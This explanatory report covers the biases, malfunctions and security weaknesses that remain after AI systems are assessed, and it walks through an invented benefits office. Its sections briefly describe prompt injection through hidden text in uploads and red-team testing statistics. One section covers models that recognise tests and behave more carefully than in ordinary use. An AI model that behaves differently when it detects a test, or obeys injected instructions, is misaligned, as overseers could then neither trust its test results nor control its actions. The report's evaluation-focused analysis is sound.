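# Biases, Malfunctions and Security Failures That Remain After AI Systems Are Assessed and Tested

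## What is still unknown after an AI system has been assessed and tested

An AI system is software that works out from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Banks use such systems to score loan applications, employers to sort CVs, and public authorities to help decide who receives support. Before using one, a careful organisation carries out an impact assessment, which is a documented study of whom the system could harm and how, and tests the system on cases with known answers. These steps catch many problems, but a system can pass both and still treat a group unfairly, fail when conditions change, be compromised by an attacker, or slowly change the society that uses it. The terms for managing these remaining problems come mostly from product safety and the study of decisions under uncertainty.

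### The benefits office, an invented case

The following case is invented. A public benefits office handles 200,000 applications a year. It buys an AI system from a software company. The system reads each file and recommends "grant", "refuse" or "check", where "check" means somebody should look into the file further. A caseworker makes the final decision.

Before launch, the company and the office tested the system on 3,000 old files for which experienced staff had already settled the right outcome. They found no wrongful refusals, meaning recommendations to refuse a person who had a right to the benefit. They then ran a pilot on 5,000 real applications.

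That record covers little of the work ahead. The 3,000 test cases equal 1.5% of one year's applications, and the pilot equals about nine days' worth. If the system wrongly recommended refusal once in every 10,000 applications, it would affect 20 people a year. Even if the test cases were a fair sample of real ones, there would be a roughly 75% chance that this fault would not appear in any of them.

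### Hazard, harm and residual risk

The standards bodies ISO and IEC defined the basic safety terms for makers of ordinary products in *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

The guide divides probability into three parts: how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event happens, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the harm. Suppose the system at the benefits office tends to misread one insurer's pension statements. Exposure is the number of applicants who send in such a statement. The hazardous event is a misreading that leads to a recommendation to refuse, and the chance of avoiding harm depends on whether the caseworker notices or the applicant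 appeals in time. Severity varies from person to person, since the same mistake may mean a fortnight's delay for one applicant and the loss of a flat for another.

The product-safety definition of harm fits this case badly, because a wrongful refusal may injure nobody's health and damage no property. The AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, covers such cases. Its definition of risk has the same two components, but its rule on risk management, published online by the European Commission as *Article 9*, requires providers to manage risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights". The European standards bodies are now adapting the product-safety method to match. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard sent out for comment in May 2026, applies the steps of finding hazards, estimating risks and controlling them to fundamental rights as well.

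Residual risk is the risk that remains after measures to reduce it have taken effect. ISO and IEC define it almost identically, as does *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST. It is part of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which many organisations follow voluntarily. NIST adds that residual risk directly affects end users and other affected people and communities. Under Article 9, a provider must reduce the residual risk of each hazard, and of the whole system, to a level it can judge acceptable.

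*Acceptable Misalignment* (Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026), a paper about robots that go on learning after release, describes residual risk as the potential for harm that remains once precautions are in place. People easily confuse this with harm that has already happened. If the benefits office has a second caseworker review every refusal, the residual risk is the chance that both caseworkers miss a wrongful one, not the harm to a family that has already lost its payment.

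All these definitions assume a list of hazards. ISO and IEC write that "safe" means protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm, and that the public is mistaken to read it as protection from all hazards. Article 9 has a similar limit. The provider must first identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks", and considers other risks later, using data from the system in use. The article covers only risks that design, development or adequate technical information can reasonably reduce. A company could therefore carefully assess every hazard on its list, judge each residual risk acceptable, and still have no estimate for a hazard that is not on the list.

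### Residual uncertainty

The term for this wider gap, "residual uncertainty", comes from business strategy. Hugh Courtney, Jane Kirkland and Patrick Viguerie, consultants at McKinsey, wrote in *Strategy Under Uncertainty* (1997) that companies tend to treat the future as either fully predictable or impossible to predict. They used the term for the uncertainty that remains after the best possible analysis. For an AI system, it means whatever is still unknown about the system's harms after the best available analysis, including harms nobody has listed.

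"Best available" means that uncertainty is residual only after reasonable efforts to reduce it have been made. If the benefits office never checked how the system treats applicants who write in a second language, and could have found out in a week, its uncertainty on that point is not yet residual. An organisation that claims residual uncertainty therefore has to show first that its assessment and tests were good.

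*Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes risk assessment as two stages. Assessors first identify hazards, then analyse how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be. Either stage can leave gaps, because assessors can miss a hazard, or find it and still have no sound way of estimating the likelihood of harm.

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for what people can measure and "uncertainty" for what they cannot. According to *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies*, he still allowed for subjective estimates of uncertain things. A security officer at the benefits office, for example, may reasonably put the chance of a serious attack next year at 10%. But that figure is a judgement and should be kept separate from a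 failure rate (the share of uses in which a defined failure happens) that came from counting cases.

Food safety assessors cannot always put a number on an uncertainty either. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which covers the methods of the European Food Safety Authority, gives two reasons. The question may be too poorly defined, or it may be clear but the assessor may lack the evidence to judge the size of the effect. Both problems occur with AI. "Does the system treat applicants fairly?" has no numerical answer until somebody chooses a measure of fairness. "How many people will give up after one wrongful refusal?" is a clear question, but the office may have no data on it.

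Andy Stirling, a scholar of science policy, made finer distinctions than Knight. *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing* summarises his scheme, which classifies situations by how much people know about the possible outcomes and about the likelihood of each. The combinations give four states. *Rethinking Disease Preparedness* applies them to disease outbreaks, and they fit AI systems just as well.

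Stirling uses the term "risk" when people know both the possible outcomes and how likely they are. For example, the benefits system misreads some handwritten dates, and the office has counted how often this happens across thousands of forms. Under "uncertainty", people know what could happen but not how likely it is. The office knows that somebody could hide instructions to the system in an uploaded document, but it has no records from which to estimate how many people will try.

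Ambiguity is disagreement about how to judge the outcomes themselves. Suppose the system marks far more self-employed applicants "check" than employees, because their income is harder to verify. Everyone accepts the figures, but the office calls this diligence, while the applicants, who wait weeks longer for their money, call it unfair. Collecting more figures would not settle which of them is right.

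In a state of ignorance, people know neither the outcomes nor their likelihoods. A risk table cannot list a harm that nobody has thought of, and examples can only come from hindsight, because anyone who can describe such a harm has already thought of it. For example, advice centres might learn which phrases lead to a grant and begin to write every application the same way, until the system flags people who apply in their own words as suspicious.

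Residual uncertainty is broader than Stirling's "uncertainty" because it also includes what he calls ambiguity and ignorance. Van Lier and colleagues make one of the same distinctions when they separate uncertainties from unknowns. They argue that established methods of responsible design rely largely on evidence and so deal with uncertainties. They also warn against relying on imagined or simulated scenarios, because nobody knows how probable those scenarios are.

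Writing down a harm moves it out of the state of ignorance, and counting how often it happens may make it an ordinary risk. Problems can also move the other way. According to the study of disaster financing, Stirling observed that new knowledge often undermines what people thought they knew. If a pilot turns up one strange refusal, the office may be less sure of its 3,000 clean test cases than before.

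According to NIST, being unable to measure a risk properly does not make that risk either high or low. The benefits office should therefore keep "we do not know how the system treats applicants with rare disabilities" in the file as an open question assigned to a named person. The office should not record the risk as zero because there has been no bad news, or refuse to launch because of this uncertainty alone without asking how bad the harm could be and whether anyone could reverse it.

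### Four kinds of problem that testing tends to miss

The problems that survive assessment and testing fall roughly into four kinds. They overlap in practice, but the methods for finding them differ.

An unforeseen bias is worse treatment of a group that nobody thought to examine. Testers compare the groups they have in mind, and a narrower subgroup, such as women over 60 with a disability, may account for only a handful of the 3,000 test cases. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview notes that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, such as one on an application for public benefits, so single decisions seldom reveal the bias either.

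An AI system can malfunction when it encounters outside conditions that it did not encounter in development, such as a redesigned form, a new law, or a surge in applications after a factory closes. Tests can cover only conditions that have already occurred or that the testers thought of. NIST warns that risks measured in a laboratory or other controlled environment may differ from those that emerge in real use, and that some risks are latent at first and increase as the system changes.

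A security weakness lets someone make the system do something its owner does not want. One example is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material the system reads and the system treats that text as an instruction. A perfect score on ordinary test files is weak evidence that the system can resist attacks, because those files come from people seeking a benefit rather than trying to break the system. Attackers also choose their input deliberately and can keep trying, so they may exploit a weakness that no random sample of files would trigger.

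Some effects on society build up over months or years, so tests miss them. Caseworkers may stop reading files closely, or people with complicated lives may hear that the office "always refuses" and stop applying. Van Lier and colleagues argue that no laboratory can simulate a society in all its complexity, so the full impact of a disruptive technology shows only after its introduction. They are writing about learning robots, but the same applies to the benefits office. A pilot covering nine days' worth of applications ends before habits change and contains no files from people who decided not to apply.

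### Who is responsible, and from when

The AI Act divides most duties between the provider and the deployer of an AI system. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which lists the Act's definitions, describes the provider as the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the person or body that uses the system under its own authority, except for private use. In the invented case, the software company is the provider and the benefits office is the deployer. An office that built its own system and ran it under its own name would be both.

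The division matters for residual uncertainty because the company and the office know different things. The company knows what data it trained the system on and where development proved difficult, while the office knows its applicants and how its staff actually work. NIST observes that developers often lack information about how others will use their system, and that deployers may not realise that their own use carries risks the developer never considered. A fact that one party knows and the other has never asked for is not residual uncertainty, because asking would resolve it.

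The heaviest duties, including the risk management of Article 9, apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU product rules, and Annex III lists sensitive uses. The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu lists access to "public services and benefits" among these uses. The next question in the flowchart is whether the system poses a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. It is hard to dispute that software poses such a risk if it recommends refusing people the money they live on.

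EU legislators postponed these duties in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, applies them from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products under Annex I. Under the original law, all the rules would have applied by August 2027. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. The others were still in development; providers that used them would be legally presumed to comply.

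If a provider supplies a high-risk system before the new rules start to apply, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. If the benefits office launched its system on 1 December 2027, a day before the rules begin, and the company never significantly changed the design, the system could process more than 500,000 applications before that deadline. Data protection and equal-treatment law would bind the office during that time, but the AI Act would not oblige the company to look for the hazards missing from its list.

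## Checking what the assessment and the tests covered

The benefits office can look for missing hazards long before the AI Act obliges its supplier to do so. It already has an impact assessment and a test report, and the first task is to check what both leave out. Gaps are easy to overlook because they often look like good results. For example, assessors who never looked for adverse effects on vulnerable groups can still truthfully write that they found none.

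*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency based on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts in five countries, shows how large a gap in coverage can be. Of the eight respondents from providers and deployers in public benefits, five raised bias and five raised privacy or data protection. None mentioned the right to social security and social assistance, although wrongly refusing benefits affects that right most directly.

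*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) separates controls, meaning procedures, documents and safeguards, from tests, which measure how a system behaves. All seven methods it lists for checking the Act's human oversight requirements are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over at any time. For robustness and safety, five of the seven are tests. An assessor could therefore tick every oversight item at the benefits office although nobody had measured how often caseworkers catch a wrong recommendation. Before looking for gaps, it helps to note beside each claim in the assessment whether a test supports it or only a control.

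### Seven things to check

Every other check depends on the intended purpose, so the reader should compare the written purpose with what staff do. The company's document might describe a tool that "supports caseworkers" but omit what happens to an applicant when the tool is wrong and the caseworker has forty files left that day. In FRA's interviews, a company developing software to detect asylum seekers' dialects saw no risk to the right to asylum, but later said that the evidence might influence the decision. An expert explained that if such software fails to recognise a dialect, officials will presume that the applicant is lying. The part on foreseeable misuse may likewise cover only fraudsters and hackers, and omit misuse by the office itself, such as treating every "check" as a suspicion of fraud.

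A report may call the people in its test data "representative" without naming the population they represent. It may give results by sex and by age but none for older women, or include a group with only eleven files, enough to reveal only the most common failures. The office's 3,000 old files also exclude everyone who gave up before finishing an application.

An audit can also miss bias against a group if it checks only the variables the system uses. FRA describes a system that assesses prisoners' risk of reoffending, violence and self-harm. Its deployer reported that two audits found no bias related to those variables, but an expert told FRA that the system appeared to assign systematically higher risk to Roma prisoners. The audits and the expert could both be right if the system has no variable for ethnicity.

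To judge whether the tests matched the conditions of use, the reader needs to know where the test files came from, over what period, and how much time staff had for them. "Files from the archive" is not enough detail, because archive clerks may have rescanned every unreadable page and set incomplete applications aside. In that case, the tests did not include the blurred phone photos that arrive in daily use.

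The version tested may differ from the version in use. A missing version number or a test date earlier than the last update is a warning sign. A change to the written instructions the system follows, or to the software that reads scans, can matter as much as a new model. If the company built its product on another firm's language model, it may not know exactly what changed. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) studied this arrangement with a bank. The company that builds the final system must comply with the AI Act, but may lack the technical information to show that it does. Under the amended European Union rules, the two firms must set out in a written agreement what information and technical access the supplier will provide. The benefits office can ask what that agreement covers.

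A system tested alone may cause harm through the systems connected to it. Suppose the fraud unit's software automatically imports every "check" and raises the applicant's risk score. The assessment might show this as an arrow to a box labelled "fraud unit", without describing what happens inside. One asylum authority in FRA's study sends AI-assisted reports to the security services and never hears back, which its respondent called "our black box".

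Assessments and tests often cover a shorter period than they appear to. If applicants have a month to appeal, a report written the week after the pilot will record few appeals, even if many refusals were wrong. An assessment with no review date has the same weakness, since it describes the system only as it was on launch day.

Finally, the reader should find out who did the assessing and what they stood to gain. Most providers of systems for the sensitive uses in Annex III may check their own conformity with the AI Act, and deployers may assess the effects on fundamental rights themselves. FRA concludes that self-assessment works properly only with independent oversight by bodies that have enough money and expertise. Where this oversight is missing, the assessment document has no names, no record of any disagreement, and no sign that anyone spoke to applicants or advice centres. Sometimes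 there is no document. One asylum deployer told FRA that respect for the rights to asylum, a fair trial and non-discrimination was among the "unspoken premises" of its system.

### What three official instruments cover

Many assessments follow an official form, and each form has gaps of its own. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the EU's online text of the rule, sets out the fundamental rights impact assessment. Public bodies, private providers of public services and some banks and insurers must complete it before they first use a high-risk system. The deployer describes:

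- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how humans will oversee the system
- what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

The assessment covers purpose, people and oversight fairly well, but it has no separate item for the version tested or for connected systems. The deployer must update the assessment if it considers that something in it has changed, so a deployer that never checks for changes may never update it. In similar cases, the deployer may also rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider, which may describe another organization's applicants.

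Since the amendment of July 2026, a deployer may also refer to relevant parts of its data protection assessment instead of rewriting them. Each reference is worth checking, because the passage it points to may not cover the harm in question. For example, a passage on who can open an applicant's file does not address what happens if the office wrongly refuses that applicant. Public authorities that want more guidance can use ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, which divides the work into five phases.

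Canada's federal departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a scored questionnaire. It has 65 questions on risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 on measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. The percentage of risk points determines which of four levels the system falls into, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". Higher levels bring stricter duties, for example on peer review and human involvement. Departments complete the form at the start of design and again before launch, then publish the result and review it on a schedule.

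If a department does not know the answer to a question, it must choose the option with the lowest score, so knowing less about a system can make it look safer. Suppose the benefits office used the form and, with full knowledge, would score 88 points, or 52%. That would put the system at Level III, "high impact". If the office did not know the answers behind four of those points, it would score 84, or just under 50%, and the system would drop to Level II.

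Under the other rule, a department that earns at least 80% of the available points for measures to reduce risk deducts 15% from its risk score. With 62 of the 77 points, the office's score of 88 would fall to about 75, or 44%, which is again Level II, but with 61 points it would get no deduction. A reader should therefore ask for the answers and the assessment's date as well as the level. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024), the Canadian designers have revised the criteria and the scoring since the form became mandatory in 2019, so levels from different years may not be comparable.

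The British government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) covers more of the seven checks. Its question lists cover misrepresented groups, combinations of characteristics such as age and disability, unexpected situations, and third-party software. It also warns that AI systems keep changing, so there is no "final version" to validate against. Teams score each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, then multiply the two scores.

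The likelihood scale can give the same fault very different scores in a busy office. Level 1, "rare", covers every probability below 5%, but it is unclear whether this means per application or per year. Suppose the benefits system wrongly recommends refusal once in 10,000 applications, and the office handles 200,000 a year. The probability per application is far below 5%, which scores 1, but at least one such error a year is almost certain, which scores 5. If the office rates the impact at 4, the fault scores either 4 or 20 out of 25. Even a failure in 4% of applications, or 8,000 a year, would count as "rare" if measured per application. Any likelihood score in the file should come with the number of uses and the period it refers to.

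### How well assessments predict harm

A complete form can still contain wrong predictions. The closest older parallel is environmental impact assessment, in which planners predict the effects of a road or power station before construction. Years later, an auditor can compare the predictions with measurements. Culhane, Friesema and Beecher (1987) made this comparison for American assessments in *Forecasts and environmental decisionmaking*.

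Early audits of environmental assessments were mostly small. Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987) collects papers from a 1985 conference in Banff, where most of the studies dealt with individual large Canadian projects. Two other audits from the period covered four assessments each. AASHTO, the association of American state highway and transport departments, later listed the accuracy of environmental predictions as a research need. Its *Comparing Actual Environmental Impacts of Projects with Predicted NEPA Environmental Impacts* describes "limited or no information" on how accurate the predictions required by US environmental law were, despite the time and money spent on them.

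This record doesn't show by what percentage the benefits office should reduce its confidence in its own assessment, and a success rate for roads might not apply to software anyway. The audit method is more useful. Before launch, the office should rewrite its most important predictions so that events could prove them wrong. For example, it could replace "the system may affect some vulnerable applicants", which almost any outcome would fit, with "in the first year, caseworkers will overturn fewer than 2% of recommendations to refuse applicants over 60".

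FRA's interviews about AI show what assessors consider, but not whether their predictions came true. None of the providers or deployers interviewed assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. Most concentrated on data protection, technical matters and legal or business risks, much as FRA had found in 2020. Awareness of discrimination had grown, but did not always change what organisations did. One employer measured bias by gender and age, but the results led to no new process or policy. The sample is small. Practice may also have improved since the interviews, which took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, before the AI Act's assessment duties applied.

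Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, argue that organisations tend to underestimate AI risks. People are generally too optimistic about their own projects, and later estimates tend to stay close to the first one mentioned. A high risk score may also delay a launch or cost money. These arguments are plausible, but they rest on general research into judgement and organisations and on well-known AI failures, so they do not show how far AI risk scores fall short of what later happens.

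Murphy and Matthews propose asking about things an assessor can verify. The assessor asks whether anyone has tested for bias, whether the use is new, and how often such incidents have happened before, instead of asking "How likely is a bias incident?" The benefits office could adopt this with little effort, since each answer needs only a supporting document. An unanswered question would go on the list of unknowns and would not lower the score.

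### When a system can recognise a test

Even a careful test may not show how a system behaves in ordinary use. Some large language models can detect from their input that they are probably being tested. The clues can include a series of invented names, a suspiciously easy opportunity to break a rule, or a question that resembles a published exam. A model that detects such clues may behave more carefully than usual, so good test results may overstate how well it behaves after deployment.

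A model's ability to recognise a test is a more serious problem for some results than for others. A model that misreads handwritten dates will probably misread them in a test too. But a test of whether a model follows a rule when nobody seems to be checking can give a misleading result if the model recognises the test. This problem only applies to models that can infer they are being tested, which a simple scoring formula cannot do.

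If the benefits system contains a language model, the office should check what the developer has published about whether the model can tell when it is being tested. This is usually in the system card, a report on the model's tests and known limits. The office can also make its own tests harder to spot by sending test files through the same upload page as real applications, with the same untidy scans. It could then compare the recommendations with those for similar real files. A clear difference would be a warning that the model may treat tests differently. If there is no difference, that result applies only to those files, and the office still cannot rule out that the model noticed other clues.

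### The benefits office's list of unknowns

From this reading, the office writes a list of open questions and gives each one a named person, a date and one of three marks. "Measurable" means the office can get enough cases to count how often something happens. "Searchable" means it can look for examples, but finding none would not prove that none exist. "Only watchable" means the effect can appear only after launch, so the office has to decide in advance what to observe.

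Questions that a phone call can settle, such as whether the fraud unit imports the "check" marks, do not belong on the list. After such calls, it might look like this:

| Open question | Mark | First step |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the system recommend refusing people who have a right to the benefit? | Measurable | Staff decide a random sample of new files without seeing the recommendations |
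| Does it make more mistakes with phone photos than with clean scans? | Measurable | Submit the same documents in both forms |
| Does it treat applicants who write in a second language worse? | Measurable | Compare its recommendations with settled outcomes for both groups |
| Does it treat applicants with rare disabilities worse? | Searchable | Ask advice centres for difficult cases |
| Can hidden text in an upload change a recommendation? | Searchable | Hire specialists to attack a copy of the system |
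| Does it behave differently when it recognises a test? | Searchable | Mix realistic test files with ordinary work |
| Will a new benefit rule confuse it? | Searchable | Write sample files under the draft rule |
| Will caseworkers stop reading files closely? | Only watchable | Record from launch how often they overrule the system |
| Will eligible people stop applying? | Only watchable | Record application numbers by district before launch |

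The office needs to act on the last two questions before launch, even though the answers will come much later. Without application numbers from before the system arrived, it could not tell whether a low number was a fall in applications or an ordinary quiet year.

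## Estimating how often unseen failures will happen

The first question on the benefits office's list, which it marked as measurable, was how often the system recommends refusing people who are entitled to the benefit. The office's tests found no such case in 3,000 files, but the true rate may still be above zero. Even when tests find no errors, statistical methods can put an upper bound on the error rate and estimate what share of future cases will be of kinds the tests did not cover. All of these estimates depend on assumptions about where the test cases came from.

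### The rule of three

If a system passes *n* independent tests without failing, the highest failure rate compatible with the results at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who set it out in 1983.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If the system fails in a share *p* of cases, it passes any one test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

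(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

For the benefits office, 3/3,000 is 0.1%. With 200,000 applications a year, its clean test is compatible with up to 200 wrongful refusals annually, though the true number may be much lower. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.1%, fewer than one in twenty such tests would come out clean. The probability that the rate is below 0.1% need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the office had reason to believe before the test.

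| Clean tests | Upper bound | Wrongful refusals a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 2 |

To lower the bound to two wrongful refusals a year, the office would have to test more files than it receives in a year. The same arithmetic applies to months of safe operation, which organisations often cite to justify wider use.

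The rule assumes the test files are a random sample of the files the system will process. The office's files came from an archive that contained no unfinished applications, so the 0.1% bound applies to files like those in the archive. The rule also assumes that somebody recognises every failure. If staff notice only 80% of wrongful refusals, the bound rises to 0.125%, or 250 a year.

The system must also stay the same. Suppose the test had found one wrongful refusal. The upper bound would then have been about 0.16%, or roughly 320 a year. If the company fixed the fault, ran the same 3,000 files again and reported no wrongful refusals, the rule of three would not apply to the second run, because the company had adjusted the system to those files. It would need to test the changed system on new files.

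The bound is hardly useful for small groups. If eleven files from one group of applicants have no failures, the exact equation still gives an upper bound of 24% on that group's failure rate.

### What a clean red-team test can prove

In a red-team test, people or programs try to make a system misbehave. For language models, testers often send a fixed list of harmful prompts (questions or instructions) and count the harmful answers. AdvBench, a widely used list, has 520 prompts. If a model answers all of them harmlessly, Kaur calculates, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model that answers one prompt in 1,000 harmfully would give no harmful answers to the 520 prompts 59.4% of the time (0.999^520 = 0.594).

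Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change a reader's mind. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1% or 0.5% of prompts. After 520 harmless answers, the odds that the rate is 1% fall to about one-fourteenth of what they were. If the two possible rates are instead one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result lowers the odds of the higher rate by only 23%. So a test that provides good evidence about a common harm can provide poor evidence about a rare one.

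Kaur examined eight test sets, the largest with 2,100 prompts. None is large enough to keep the chance of missing a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts below 5%, which would take 2,995 prompts. For a harm that occurs once in 100 prompts, 299 are enough, and seven of the eight sets have that many. Kaur had to assume these harm rates because developers publish few real ones.

These figures count every prompt as an independent test. But test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of prompts per template and *ρ* measures how closely results within a template agree (0 means no more than chance, 1 means completely). Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the approximate number of independent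 tests.

Suppose the office's 3,000 files came in groups of 25, each prepared by one advice centre, and *ρ* was 0.1. The design effect would be 3.4, so the files would be equivalent to about 880 independent tests. The upper bound would rise to about 0.34%, or 680 wrongful refusals a year. Kaur treats this correction as rough and recommends that developers also publish a bound from a statistical model of the groups.

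An estimated failure rate also depends on what the testers count. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, reports that four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and as Kaur notes, the card does not give the number of harmful responses among all 1,640, which is needed to estimate how often users would receive one. Similarly, an expert who tries 100 attacks in a row, adapting each to the last reply, has run one independent test rather than 100.

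Testing a system on thousands of independent prompts can put an upper limit on its failure rate in real use only if those prompts resemble real ones. Kaur compared two lists of test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of text similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary users. The lists may be closer to what attackers type, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

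A test gives stronger evidence when safe and unsafe systems perform more differently on it, and increasing that difference is often better than making the test longer. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a team of skilled attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so their failure would be nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to give equally strong evidence about a one-in-1,000 harm. If the attackers would instead succeed against 85% of safe models, their failure would be only 1.5 times as likely with a safe model. If they would succeed equally often against both, their failure would provide no evidence.

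To find out how well a test distinguishes faulty systems from sound ones, testers need a system known to be faulty. The benefits office could ask the company for a copy with a planted fault, such as refusing everyone whose pension statement comes from a certain insurer. If the testers miss it, their failure to find faults in the real system is weak evidence that it has none. They should also test a copy believed to be sound, since testers who report faults in every system may find the planted one without being able to tell a faulty system from a sound one.

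### Forecasting failures from near misses

Language models can give different answers to the same query, so a query that gets a harmless answer today may get a harmful one tomorrow. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. Measuring it shows how close each query came to a failure, even if no failure happened. Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to forecast failures across many more queries.

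Their method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in a small test, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score above it. Extending the line estimates the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

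Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight line holds, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then have about a 1.7% chance of producing a harmful answer, although the testers might never have seen one.

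To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write large sets of queries asking for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast how likely the worst of 90,000 was to produce a harmful output, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. Most of these experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same instructions.

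The benefits office could use the same idea if its system reported how close it came to recommending refusal for each application. The 3,000 clean files would then provide some information about near misses. A forecast within a factor of ten is still rough, but it could show the office that failures are likely at a scale it has not tested.

Measuring the elicitation probabilities themselves takes a lot of computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to several models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, responded harmfully to 1.6% of the questions when they took only its most likely answer. When they tried each question 10,000 times, it responded harmfully at least once to 74%.

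Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, collect its harmful answers, and then correct for the alteration. If the altered copy is 100 times as likely as the original to produce an answer, that answer counts as one-hundredth of a failure. This gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights and relies on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful.

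A buyer such as the benefits office rarely has access to the model's weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of a rare event by only sending prompts and reading the answers. The method splits the event into a series of more likely steps and multiplies their probabilities. Suppose one prompt in ten leads to an unusually long answer, one in ten of those to a far longer one, and one in ten of those to an extremely long one. The probability of an extremely long answer is then one in 1,000. Each step continues from the prompts that produced the longest answers so far, so the method needs far fewer queries than random sampling.

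Eshra and colleagues tested this on twelve models, including the commercial models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and measured the probability of extremely long answers with as few as 200 queries. But these probabilities apply to artificial prompts that a program assembled from fragments of text. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the probabilities as failure rates in real use.

### When the queries change

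Jones and colleagues did not study what happens if users start sending different queries. Later experiments suggest that small changes in wording can have a large effect. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful questions without trying to trick the target model. For one question, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from about one in a million to 19%.

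*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind the straight-line forecast. The line must stay nearly straight well beyond the test data, and the test must include the kinds of query that will cause the worst failures. If the test leaves out a rare kind, the line describes only the other queries, and the forecast may be far too low. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

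Better forecasting methods cannot fully solve this, because no forecast from common queries alone can succeed if a model's behaviour on them carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore retrained the models so that their worst failures followed the line more closely. In two purpose-built experiments, this reduced the average squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 and about 60. The approach is promising for developers, but the benefits office could not apply it to a system it bought.

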